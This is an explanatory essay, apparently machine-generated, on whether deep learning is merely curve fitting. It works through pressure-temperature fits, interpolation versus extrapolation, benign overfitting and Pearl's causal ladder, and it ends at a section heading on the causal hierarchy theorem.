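# Is deep learning only sophisticated curve fitting?

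## What does it mean to say that deep learning is only curve fitting?

Deep learning is the method behind most present-day artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer then changes the parameters until the function's outputs match a large body of examples. Adjusting the parameters of a chosen function to fit observed data is called curve fitting, and scientists were doing it long before there were computers.

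On the deflationary view, the main thing to know about deep learning is that it is curve fitting at large scale, different only in degree from older fitted models. People who hold this view usually conclude that there are things such systems can never learn, or that their test results are worth little. Whether those conclusions follow depends on what fitting involves, so it helps to start with a small example.

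### From a straight line to a language model

In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, the philosopher Sober (2002) describes heating a sealed pot to several temperatures and measuring the pressure of the gas inside at each one. Suppose that temperatures of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units give pressures of 3.1, 4.8, 7.0, 9.2 and 10.9 (numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy). The points lie close to a straight line, y = a + bx, where x is temperature and y is pressure. The method of least squares chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the measured pressures and those on the line, which here gives a = 1 and b = 2. The line passes through 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the differences are 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.10, and every other straight line gives a larger total.

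For a line, a formula gives the best a and b directly. Gradient descent is a slower method that reaches the same answer and also works for functions that have no such formula. Suppose it starts with a = 0 and b = 0. The *loss*, which measures how badly the function fits, is here the average squared miss, and it starts at 57.0. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change in a and b lowers the loss fastest. One short step in that direction takes the parameters to 0.14 and 0.50 and the loss to 33.2. After a few thousand steps, the parameters settle at 1 and 2, with a loss of 0.02. Both methods came out of astronomy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak recounts in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that Gauss and Legendre independently invented least squares around 1800 to predict orbits, and that Cauchy devised gradient descent in 1847.

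A neural network replaces a + bx with a more flexible function, usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the standard form, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by some parameters, adds others, and passes the results through a simple fixed function. The most common choice for this function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding one such unit to the line 1 + 2x gives 1 + 2x + c·max(0, x − 3), which follows the old line up to x = 3 and then continues with a slope of 2 + c. Thousands of units in many layers produce a surface made of flat facets, and training tilts and shifts the facets until the surface lies near the data. Freeborn trained a network with about 700 parameters on 262,144 points from a smooth artificial landscape with a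 peak and a crater, and the network produced a recognisable copy built from flat pieces. Freeborn concludes that, taken literally, neural networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters".

Linear regression also minimises a loss over data, as Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism*, so the training procedure doesn't set deep learning apart from simpler curve fitting either. Deep learning differs in the class of functions it fits and in its use of backpropagation, an efficient algorithm for computing how the loss responds to every parameter at once.

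A chatbot also fits this description, though less obviously. A language model is a function from a text to a list of probabilities, one for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of the input "The cat is on the", for which a likely next token is "mat". The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If "mat" got a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; once training has raised that to 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Billions of small corrections of this kind, over a large part of the internet, produce a model that writes fluently, one token at a time. Developers then usually train it further. In one common method, people rank alternative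 answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide more changes to the language model's parameters. This stage has a different target, but it still adjusts θ to improve a number.

Image generators learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and some game-playing programs learn to predict how promising a position is. Rothschild argues that it took a good deal of ingenuity to put such different problems into a form that this one procedure could solve, which accounts of deep learning as a triumph of computing power tend to leave out.

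### What a test score measures

A low loss on the examples used for fitting proves little, because a function with enough parameters can store them. Practitioners therefore fit the parameters on *training data* and then measure the error on *test data* that they have held back, as textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describe. They hope to find generalization, meaning correct performance on cases that were not in the training data.

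The test score comes with a mathematical guarantee. If an image classifier gets 5% of 10,000 test pictures wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is below 6.3%. This calculation uses a special case of a bound in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025). Except with probability δ, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of test cases. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the guarantee is as good for a network with a trillion parameters as for a straight line.

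The calculation above applies only if the test pictures are independent draws from the same distribution as the pictures the classifier will meet in use, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Millière and Buckner note that ordinary training makes a similar assumption about the training and test data. Under distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from those used for training and testing, the classifier may still do well, but its test score no longer gives an upper limit on its errors.

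### Many curves through the same points

Trouble of this kind is much older than neural networks. The five pressure readings fit the line y = 1 + 2x closely, but another curve fits them perfectly:

y = 1 + 2x + (17/60)(x − 3) − (1/12)(x − 3)³

| Temperature | Measured pressure | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
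| 4 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| 6 | none | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 | none | 21.0 | −5.6 |

At a temperature of 10 the cubic gives a negative pressure, which is impossible for a gas in a pot. Other curves also fit the data perfectly. Adding k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) to the cubic, for any number k, gives a curve that still passes through every point, because the added term is zero at all five measured temperatures. At a temperature of 6 this curve differs from the cubic by 120k, so a suitable k will produce any prediction there. John von Neumann reportedly joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth, meaning that a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

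Held-out data solve part of the problem. A test reading at a temperature of 2.5 would show that the wilder curves predict badly, but it would hardly separate the line from the cubic. They differ there by 0.13, which is less than some of the line's own errors. No amount of testing between 1 and 5 would show whether either is accurate at 10, where they differ by 26.6.

Scientists faced with such a choice usually take the smoother curve, even when it fits slightly less well. Sober asks what justifies this preference and finds no general answer. Even measuring simplicity is hard. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". But the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. In a language with that word, the odd hypothesis is as short as the ordinary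 one: "all emeralds are grue". Anyone who favours the shortest description therefore still has to justify using one vocabulary over the other.

Many functions can fit the same data, and a learner's tendency to prefer some of them over others is its inductive bias. Sometimes the bias is written into the loss. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. The polynomial can bend as much as the data require, but if the points lie on a straight line, the learner chooses that line. In deep networks, much of the bias is less visible. According to the review *Deep learning* (2021), the training algorithm itself appears to favour some of the many functions that match the data exactly.

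### Simulations that people tune

Defenders of the deflationary view often compare networks with tuned simulations, another kind of fitted model. The equations in a tuned simulation come from theory, and its builders adjust the uncertain parameters to match observations. Climate models are the standard example. Their equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat come from physics, but many processes, such as those in clouds, are too small or too complex to calculate in full. Modellers approximate these processes with submodels, most of which contain parameters whose exact values are unknown. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin et al., 2017) defines tuning as adjusting these parameters to bring the whole model into line with aspects of the observed climate.

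*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives an unusually frank account of the practice. In 2013, after correcting some programming errors, the team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found that the model's climate sensitivity, the warming it eventually produces when carbon dioxide doubles, had roughly doubled to about 7 degrees Celsius. The previous version had already simulated more warming than occurred in the twentieth century, so the team tried to lower the sensitivity to about 3 degrees. The most effective parameter controlled how strongly rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the surrounding air, and the team raised it tenfold in early tests. The sensitivity later rose again to nearly 5 degrees. Other changes to the clouds brought it back down but threatened to worsen the simulated sea ice and rainfall over tropical land. The final model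 had a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees and matched the recorded warming very well.

Climate models also have the many-curves problem. A model with low sensitivity and weak cooling from airborne particles can show the same past warming as one with high sensitivity and strong cooling, but their predictions will diverge for a future where greenhouse gases dominate. Mauritsen and Roeckner therefore call a match with the record a necessary but insufficient test. More detailed data can rule out some of these combinations. In their own model, for example, high sensitivity offset by strong cooling would have made the later twentieth century too cold.

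A tuned simulation still differs from a network. The mixing parameter stands for something in the atmosphere, and no setting of it alters the laws of motion in the rest of the model. By contrast, a network's users could not name anything that its individual parameters stand for. The philosopher Boge (2024) draws this contrast in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Where observations run out, theory still constrains the simulation, but a network depends mostly on its inductive bias. Someone who already distrusts tuned simulations therefore has more reason to worry about networks.

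### Pearl's remark and three claims

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning with probabilities, did much to popularise the phrase "curve fitting" as a description of deep learning. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl described all the impressive achievements of deep learning as "just fitting a curve to data". Pearl's complaint was that such systems handle only associations, meaning statistical relations between observed variables, and so cannot work out what would happen if someone intervened. People who quote the remark tend to leave out that Pearl also admired machine learning. When the interviewer suggested otherwise, Pearl replied, "No, I'm very impressed", because nobody had expected fitting alone to solve so many problems.

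Someone who says that deep learning is only curve fitting may be making any of three claims. The first is that a deep network is a function fitted to data. The second is that a system made this way cannot acquire certain things, such as knowledge of causes, the meanings of words or a fully general rule. The third is that success on held-out data gives little reason to trust the network under new conditions. The first claim is true, but the other two do not follow from it.

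The pot example shows that knowing a function was fitted isn't enough to tell how it will do in new conditions. At constant volume, the pressure of an ordinary gas rises with temperature in very nearly a straight line, so the line that least squares fitted to the five readings is close to the true law and predicts the pressure well at a temperature of 10. The cubic fitted to the same readings is badly wrong there. Being fitted also doesn't establish a limit on what a network can learn. Large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, including ones that add numbers correctly or give the right answer to a question about causes, and knowing that training produced a function doesn't settle which one it produced.

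Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy to argue that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in less impressive terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The problem is the word *just*. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why someone who calls a language model just a next-token predictor should not go further and call it just a number cruncher. Neither point shows that a network has any particular capacity, but both show that someone who denies it one needs a further premise.

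Serious defenders of the deflationary view support it with premises about the limits of fitting data. Pearl argues that associations alone do not determine the effects of actions. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" start from the premise that text contains the forms of language but not their meanings. The argument about the limit on testing assumes that little constrains a flexible function's outputs once the data distribution shifts. Any of these premises may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

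The two limits can also occur separately. A falling barometer is a good guide to storms although it does not cause them, so a predictor that has learned only associations can be reliable for as long as conditions hold. A system that has learned the correct law might be impossible to tell from one that has not if nobody tests them outside a narrow range.

Boge asks what could make networks special as scientific tools if they are "nothing but parametrized functions". Boge's example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein program, which predicted two thirds of the test structures in a 2020 contest to within experimental accuracy. Specialists who read the full description were slightly disappointed to find mostly familiar parts. Boge concedes the point but replies that a human body is, biochemically speaking, just a hugely complex molecule, yet it contains a brain, and simpler molecules can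 do nothing comparable. This analogy shows only that complexity could matter. Boge also proposes that networks develop internal structures that serve some of the functions concepts serve for people, but fail in ways that concepts would not. If so, a network might succeed by using features of the data for which no scientist yet has a concept, and scientists could predict results before they understood them. Checking this proposal requires experiments on particular networks, because it is about what is inside them.

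### Is the difference only one of degree?

The deflationary view also holds that deep learning differs only in degree from older fitted models. Barak disputes this, while conceding that the mathematics and the code are nearly identical to those of ordinary model fitting. He argues that someone who relied on classical statistics would have expected the wrong results. Textbooks describe a trade-off in which a more flexible function can come closer to the truth but is also more affected by chance features of the sample, so a model of intermediate size is best. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrongly concluded from this trade-off that general-purpose networks would be inadequate for hard problems of perception and that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. A classical statistician would also expect a mixture of unrelated data sources to make learning harder,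 but large networks trained on more varied data tend to do better.

Barak thinks that training a network is more like teaching a student than estimating a quantity, because what the network learns in one task is useful in others. His best evidence is an experiment with Bansal and Nakkiran. They joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another, where one had been trained with labels and the other without them on a quite different loss. The combined network lost little accuracy. Two different fitting problems had apparently led to similar internal representations, which is hard to explain if each network is only a curve drawn through its own set of points. Barak admits that the comparison with a student is far from perfect.

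Wilson, by contrast, argues that some of the behaviour that made neural networks look strange requires no new account of generalization. Networks can fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict well, and their test error can fall, rise and then fall again as they grow. Wilson reproduces both effects with simple linear models and polynomials, and explains them with the decades-old theory that a very flexible model can generalize if it also favours simple solutions.

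Barak and Wilson disagree less than they seem to. Barak treats the puzzle of how oversized models predict well as inessential to his case, and Wilson counts representation learning among the relatively distinctive features of deep networks. Wilson's examples strongly support a difference of degree on the puzzle of oversized models, but they do not address the stitched networks. If deep learning differs in kind from older fitting, the difference probably lies there, in the representations a network learns as it fits the data.

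Researchers can inspect all of the fitting rule, but they can't tell from the rule alone what a trained network will do with an input unlike its examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", yet still has to argue that a theory is on its way. For now, researchers mostly have to try such inputs to find out how the network handles them.

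## Do neural networks only fill in between their training examples?

People who call deep learning curve fitting often argue that a network can only fill in between its training examples. The cubic curve through the pressure readings was reasonable between temperatures of 1 and 5 but absurd at 10, and they expect networks to fail in the same way because networks are also fitted to data. Statisticians call a prediction inside the region that the data cover interpolation, and a prediction outside it extrapolation. If networks can only interpolate, a good test score is little reason to trust them on inputs unlike their training data. Much of the dispute is about how to decide which inputs lie outside the region.

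### Flat pieces and straight lines

The shape of the function that a network computes gives the argument some support. Engineers use the name rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for the common kind of unit that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose that training on the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 has produced a very small network, consisting of a straight line and two ReLUs:

f(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

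Both units give zero below x = 1, and the slope there is 1. One unit switches on at x = 1 and raises the slope to 3. The other switches on at x = 2 and raises it to 5.

| x | True square | Network |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |

Between the training points, the network's error is never more than 0.25. At x = 10 the error is 56, because no unit switches on after x = 2 and the slope stays at 5 from there on.

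Large ReLU networks work the same way in more dimensions. For any input, each unit is either on or off. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and within region k the network computes a linear function, f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ. Balestriero and Baraniuk developed this description in *Mad Max* (2018), and Freeborn calls it the spline theory of neural networks. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. A straight path leading away from the data can enter each region only once, so it eventually reaches a last region, where the output changes in a straight line.

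This is a danger when an input such as time or temperature can go far beyond its training range, as it may for a learned scientific model. Even then, the straight continuation may be correct, as it nearly is for the gas in the pot. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so a photograph of an unfamiliar dog is not "far out" in this sense. Language models multiply some of their internal signals together, so they are not exactly piecewise linear.

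### The odd numbers

The best-known experiment behind the argument dates from 1997, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives. He described it again in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Each input node stood for one binary digit, so the number 7 switched on the nodes for 4, 2 and 1. The training examples were all even numbers. The networks learned to copy these and some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network answered 14. Adding more units or layers did not help. People usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty, according to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021).

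The network failed because it was trained only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the signal that comes through it, and no signal ever came from the last input node, so its connections kept their random starting values. The last output node had a target of zero in every example, so it learned to stay off. With that digit off, 15 (1111 in binary) becomes 14 (1110).

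That answer fits the training data perfectly. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" give the same output for every even number, so which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) compared several designs on the same task, using even numbers up to 30 for training and odd numbers up to 31 for testing. A simple network with separate weights for each digit failed. A convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position, copied the odd numbers correctly because it applied what it had learned from the other digits to the last one. Another design turned the digits into a single number and then fitted a straight line, which works for numbers of any size.

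Marcus grants that convolution solves problems of this type but says it isn't a general solution. That is fair, since the designers of the successful networks knew in advance that all the digits should be treated alike. But those networks were fitted to data too, so fitting can't have caused the failure. A separate question is whether a network can find a general rule with less help from its designers, as some seem to in the late jump in test accuracy known as grokking.

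### Comparing new inputs with stored examples

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, offered a more general argument, based on an older method called a kernel machine. A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts by comparing each new input with them. In its simplest form, its output is

y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where x is the new input, xᵢ is a stored example, the kernel K measures how similar they are, and aᵢ sets how much that example counts. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent in very small steps computes something close to this formula, whatever its design.

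The proof follows what each example does during training. At every step, each example pushes the parameters a little, and the push also changes the network's predictions for other inputs. The change at x is large if the outputs at x and at the example depend on the parameters in similar ways. The kernel in the theorem adds up this agreement over the whole path that the parameters take:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

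Here ∇y(x) is a list of how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. The final prediction is therefore the untrained network's prediction plus a contribution from every training example.

The straight line a + bx from the pot example shows how this works. Its output increases by 1 when a increases by 1, and by x when b increases by 1, so the agreement between two temperatures x and x′ is 1 + xx′. The first step of gradient descent raised the prediction for a temperature of 10 from 0 to 5.14. The five readings, in order of temperature, contributed 0.14, 0.40, 0.87, 1.51 and 2.22 to that increase.

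Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorise their examples and match new inputs against them. This would explain why their performance can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example. Domingos also doubts the common belief that networks discover new representations of the data.

The pot example, however, gives a reason to doubt that the theorem sets any limit on extrapolation. The theorem applies to the fitted line as much as to any network, and the line predicts the pressure well at a temperature of 10. Under the line's kernel, the reading at 5 has an agreement of 51 with a temperature of 10 and only 16 with a temperature of 3, although 3 is much closer to 5. Two inputs can therefore be similar in the theorem's sense without being near each other. Domingos makes a related point about the peaks of a sine wave, which can be close together under the new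 kernel however far apart they are on the x-axis.

The measure of similarity is also partly learned. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that in most uses of kernel machines, someone chooses the kernel by hand in advance. The kernel in the theorem instead depends on the path the parameters take during training, which depends on the data. So even if a network compares new inputs with old ones, it may have learned much about which inputs to treat as alike, and this is much of what people mean by a representation.

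In an ordinary kernel machine, aᵢ and b are fixed numbers, but Domingos notes that in the theorem they vary with the new input x. This makes the formula much less restrictive, since almost any function can take this form if the weights can change with the input. The proof also assumes training steps so small that the parameters follow a smooth path, and Domingos leaves open how well the result holds with larger steps.

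### Inside or outside the training data?

This leaves open which inputs lie outside the region that the training data cover. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define a prediction as interpolation if the input lies in the *convex hull* of the training data, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a line, it is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

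When data has many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull of the training examples. Three corners of a square form a triangle, and the fourth corner is outside it. Likewise, each corner of a cube in any number of dimensions is outside the hull of the others. A cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, and a network trained on all but one would still have to extrapolate to the last. Marcus's binary numbers are also corners of a cube, so by this definition 6 and 14, which the networks copied correctly, were just as much outside the training data as 15.

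Data that fill a space evenly show the same effect. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. It implies that when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. This is about 670,000 points for d = 50 and about 11 trillion for d = 100. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers.

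Real photographs don't fill their space evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested actual pictures. In one test, they took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each picture internally and kept a random selection of them. With 10 numbers, 92% of the CIFAR test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 21% did, and with 30, none did. They conclude that networks in use nearly always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense doesn't indicate that a prediction will be bad. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that such data require extrapolation even when the training and test cases come from the same distribution.

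Defenders of the interpolation argument can answer that they didn't have the hull in mind. In a set of photographs of a clock with a single hand, each photograph has thousands of pixels, but one number, the angle of the hand, determines them all. A picture with the hand midway between 2 and 3 lies between the pictures for 2 and 3 in the obvious sense, but it isn't a weighted average of them, because averaging those two pictures gives two faint hands. The pictures form a curve in the space of all possible images, and mathematicians call such a curve or surface inside a larger space a *manifold*.

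François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, holds that most natural data lie near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and that networks generalize by interpolating along them. This kind of interpolation requires training examples that cover the manifold densely, according to Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, an overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook. Most of the predictions that Balestriero and colleagues count as extrapolation are interpolation by Chollet's definition.

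Bonnasse-Gahot tested this idea on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs (*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, 2022). Each network represented a picture by 128 numbers just before giving its answer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these numbers to a few and then reconstruct all 128, which he fed back into the classifier. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In these smaller spaces, almost all the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

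The same experiments also cast doubt on whether the hull measures anything useful. When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 numbers, about half of the test pictures fell inside the hull, so the two groups could be compared. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the classifier would be right. Distance to the nearest training picture was a much better predictor, and the classifier was more likely to be right about closer pictures. This is good evidence for the interpolation argument, though it comes from fairly small networks and two simple tasks.

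Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and they are compatible, since a prediction can be outside the hull and still between its neighbours on a manifold. But Chollet's version has its own weakness, because nobody can draw the manifold of all sensible text as they can the manifold of clock pictures. A defender could therefore describe every success as interpolation on some manifold and every failure as a step off it, and the claim that networks only interpolate would predict nothing. The claim makes predictions only if someone fixes a measure of distance before looking at the results, as Bonnasse-Gahot did.

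Even where networks do only interpolate, people who make that claim may be conceding more than they intend. Filling in between two angles of a clock hand is easy once a network has found the angle among thousands of pixels. Finding the angle is the harder part, and the phrase "only interpolation" leaves it out.

### Networks that can fit anything

The older theory of fitting also gives little reason to expect very large networks to fill in well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with labels drawn at random. A picture of a cat might now be labelled "ship", so there was nothing to learn except the list of labels. They then trained standard networks on these data without changing the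 settings.

One of these networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, and training took only modestly longer than usual. It scored 9.78% on test pictures, about the same as guessing. When the same network was trained on the real labels, it also reached 100% on the training pictures, but it classified 86 to 89% of the test pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network learned over 95% of about a million random labels.

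Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as their network had.

Classical learning theory explains good generalization by limits on what a learner can fit. A set of functions has low *capacity* if it can match few of the possible labellings of the data. If a learner restricted to such a set fits the real labels well, the fit is unlikely to be an accident, and theorems guarantee that the training error will be close to the true error. A network that can fit random labels has no such restriction, so it could have reached a perfect training score even if there were no pattern to find. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual methods for discouraging overly complicated solutions, and the network still got about 86% of the test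 pictures right.

The difficulty is clearer when the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels are random enough that even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. A network that fits every training label then has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 5%. More training examples can't shrink the gap between the two below 5%, so no theorem can prove that the gap is smaller.

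Researchers call this *benign interpolation*, using "interpolation" in a different sense, to mean passing exactly through every training point. It doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which give conditions that guarantee success but leave open what happens when those conditions aren't met. Nor does it affect the guarantee from held-out test data, which never depended on the number of parameters. But it does count against the common argument that a network with room to memorise everything must only be memorising. When only the labels were changed, so that they had nothing to do with the pictures, the same network with the same settings memorised instead of generalising.

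### Does simplicity explain it?

The usual explanation, which Wilson also favours, is that training tends to find a simple function among all those that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on a problem small enough to analyse thoroughly. Their networks learned functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, and trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. About 18 billion billion (2⁶⁴) functions fit the training data perfectly but differ on the other 64 combinations. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on those combinations.

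The networks did far better when the target function was simple, meaning that its list of 128 answers could be compressed into a short description. Mingard and colleagues then weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by starting training from more widely spread parameters. The altered networks still fitted the training data perfectly but made more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Because the experiment changed the preference directly, it is strong evidence that the preference matters, at least in networks like these.

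Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that such explanations still leave a gap. Classical learning theory seems to give a mathematical basis for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, but its theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions, meaning its low capacity. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting that kind of simplicity with good generalization.

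The two kinds of simplicity do not always occur together. The functions sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter, α, and each is short to write down, but the set has unlimited capacity. For any number of points, we can place the points so that, for each possible pattern of positive and negative signs, some value of α produces it. Conversely, a set of ten very complicated functions has low capacity, and the classical guarantee applies to it in full. How simple a single function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as in Goodman's "grue" example. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that calling a network's preference "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

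Some theorems do apply to individual networks. They guarantee a low error for any trained network that can be compressed enough, and they can give useful limits on the error of real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these limits are tight only if the functions that fit the data also have short descriptions in a coding scheme chosen beforehand, and whether they do depends on the data.

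This seems right, and the results of Mingard and colleagues support it. The preference for simple functions helped when the target was simple but was of little use otherwise, and they name structured data as the other half of their explanation. Nobody has explained in general why real data so often have the kind of structure that networks favour. Perhaps the world is simple in the relevant way, or perhaps people collect and sort data in ways that make patterns easy to find. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward give a narrower answer, arguing that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

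Researchers would have to work out an answer of this last kind separately for each field. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and others, who argue that the bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

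## Can a learner that sees only associations predict the effects of an action?

Hospital records might show that patients who took a certain drug survived far more often than those who did not. A network fitted to the records could accurately predict who will survive, as long as doctors keep prescribing the drug in the same way. But the records alone may not be enough to determine whether giving the drug to everyone would save lives. Judea Pearl's case against deep learning rests on this difference between predicting who will survive and predicting the effect of giving the drug. His argument applies even to a network that has learned the pattern in the records perfectly, however close new inputs are to the training data.

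### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, which Pearl elsewhere calls the ladder of causation. The first level is association, which covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions at this level are about P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happened.

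The second level is intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside. For example, a shop might want to predict what would happen to sales if it doubled the price of toothpaste. Its records may include months when the price was that high, but the price may have risen then because of a shortage that also changed what customers bought. Pearl writes the probability of y when x is set from outside as P(y | do(x)), to distinguish it from P(y | x), where x is only observed.

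Questions on the third level are *counterfactual*, meaning they are about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? An experiment on many people can show how often aspirin works, but nobody can give this person the same headache again and withhold the pill.

Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and that fitting a function to observed data provides only information from the first level, association. Some researchers object that deep learning differs from textbook curve fitting because its training aims to avoid overfitting, or matching the accidents of a sample. Pearl replies that this aim makes no difference, because a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays on the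 first level, however sophisticated the property. He told Quanta Magazine that the insufficiency of associations is "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

### Two models with the same data

Proving this requires a mathematical definition of an action. Ordinary equations don't provide one, because they can be read in either direction. An equation that links a barometer reading to a coming storm doesn't specify that moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather.

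Pearl's solution is the *structural causal model*. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: the observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, the probabilities of those background variables, and one function for each observed variable. Each function computes its variable from the background variables and the observed variables that directly cause it. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. The altered model gives the probabilities that hold after the action.

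Two small models show why the distinction matters. In model A, X is a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1. Y copies X nine times out of ten and takes the other value the rest of the time. In model B, Y is the fair coin, and X copies Y nine times out of ten.

| Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 and Y = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| X = 1 and Y = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 and Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
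| X = 0 and Y = 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Y = 1 given X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y = 1 given do(X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both models produce each pair of values with the same frequency, so observation alone can't distinguish them. If someone forces X to be 1, Y is also 1 nine times in ten in A. In B, forcing X breaks its link to Y, so Y is still 1 only half the time.

A method that uses only the observed frequencies receives the same input in both cases. As Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, it would have to return two different numbers for that input to be right about both. Collecting a billion more pairs would only make the estimates of the same four frequencies more precise.

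We can also use Model A to answer questions on the third level. Suppose that X and Y were both 1. If X had been 0, Y would certainly have been 0 too, because Y copied X correctly on this occasion and the background stays fixed. An experiment that sets X to 0 gives Y = 0 only nine times in ten, because a copying error can occur on each new trial.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

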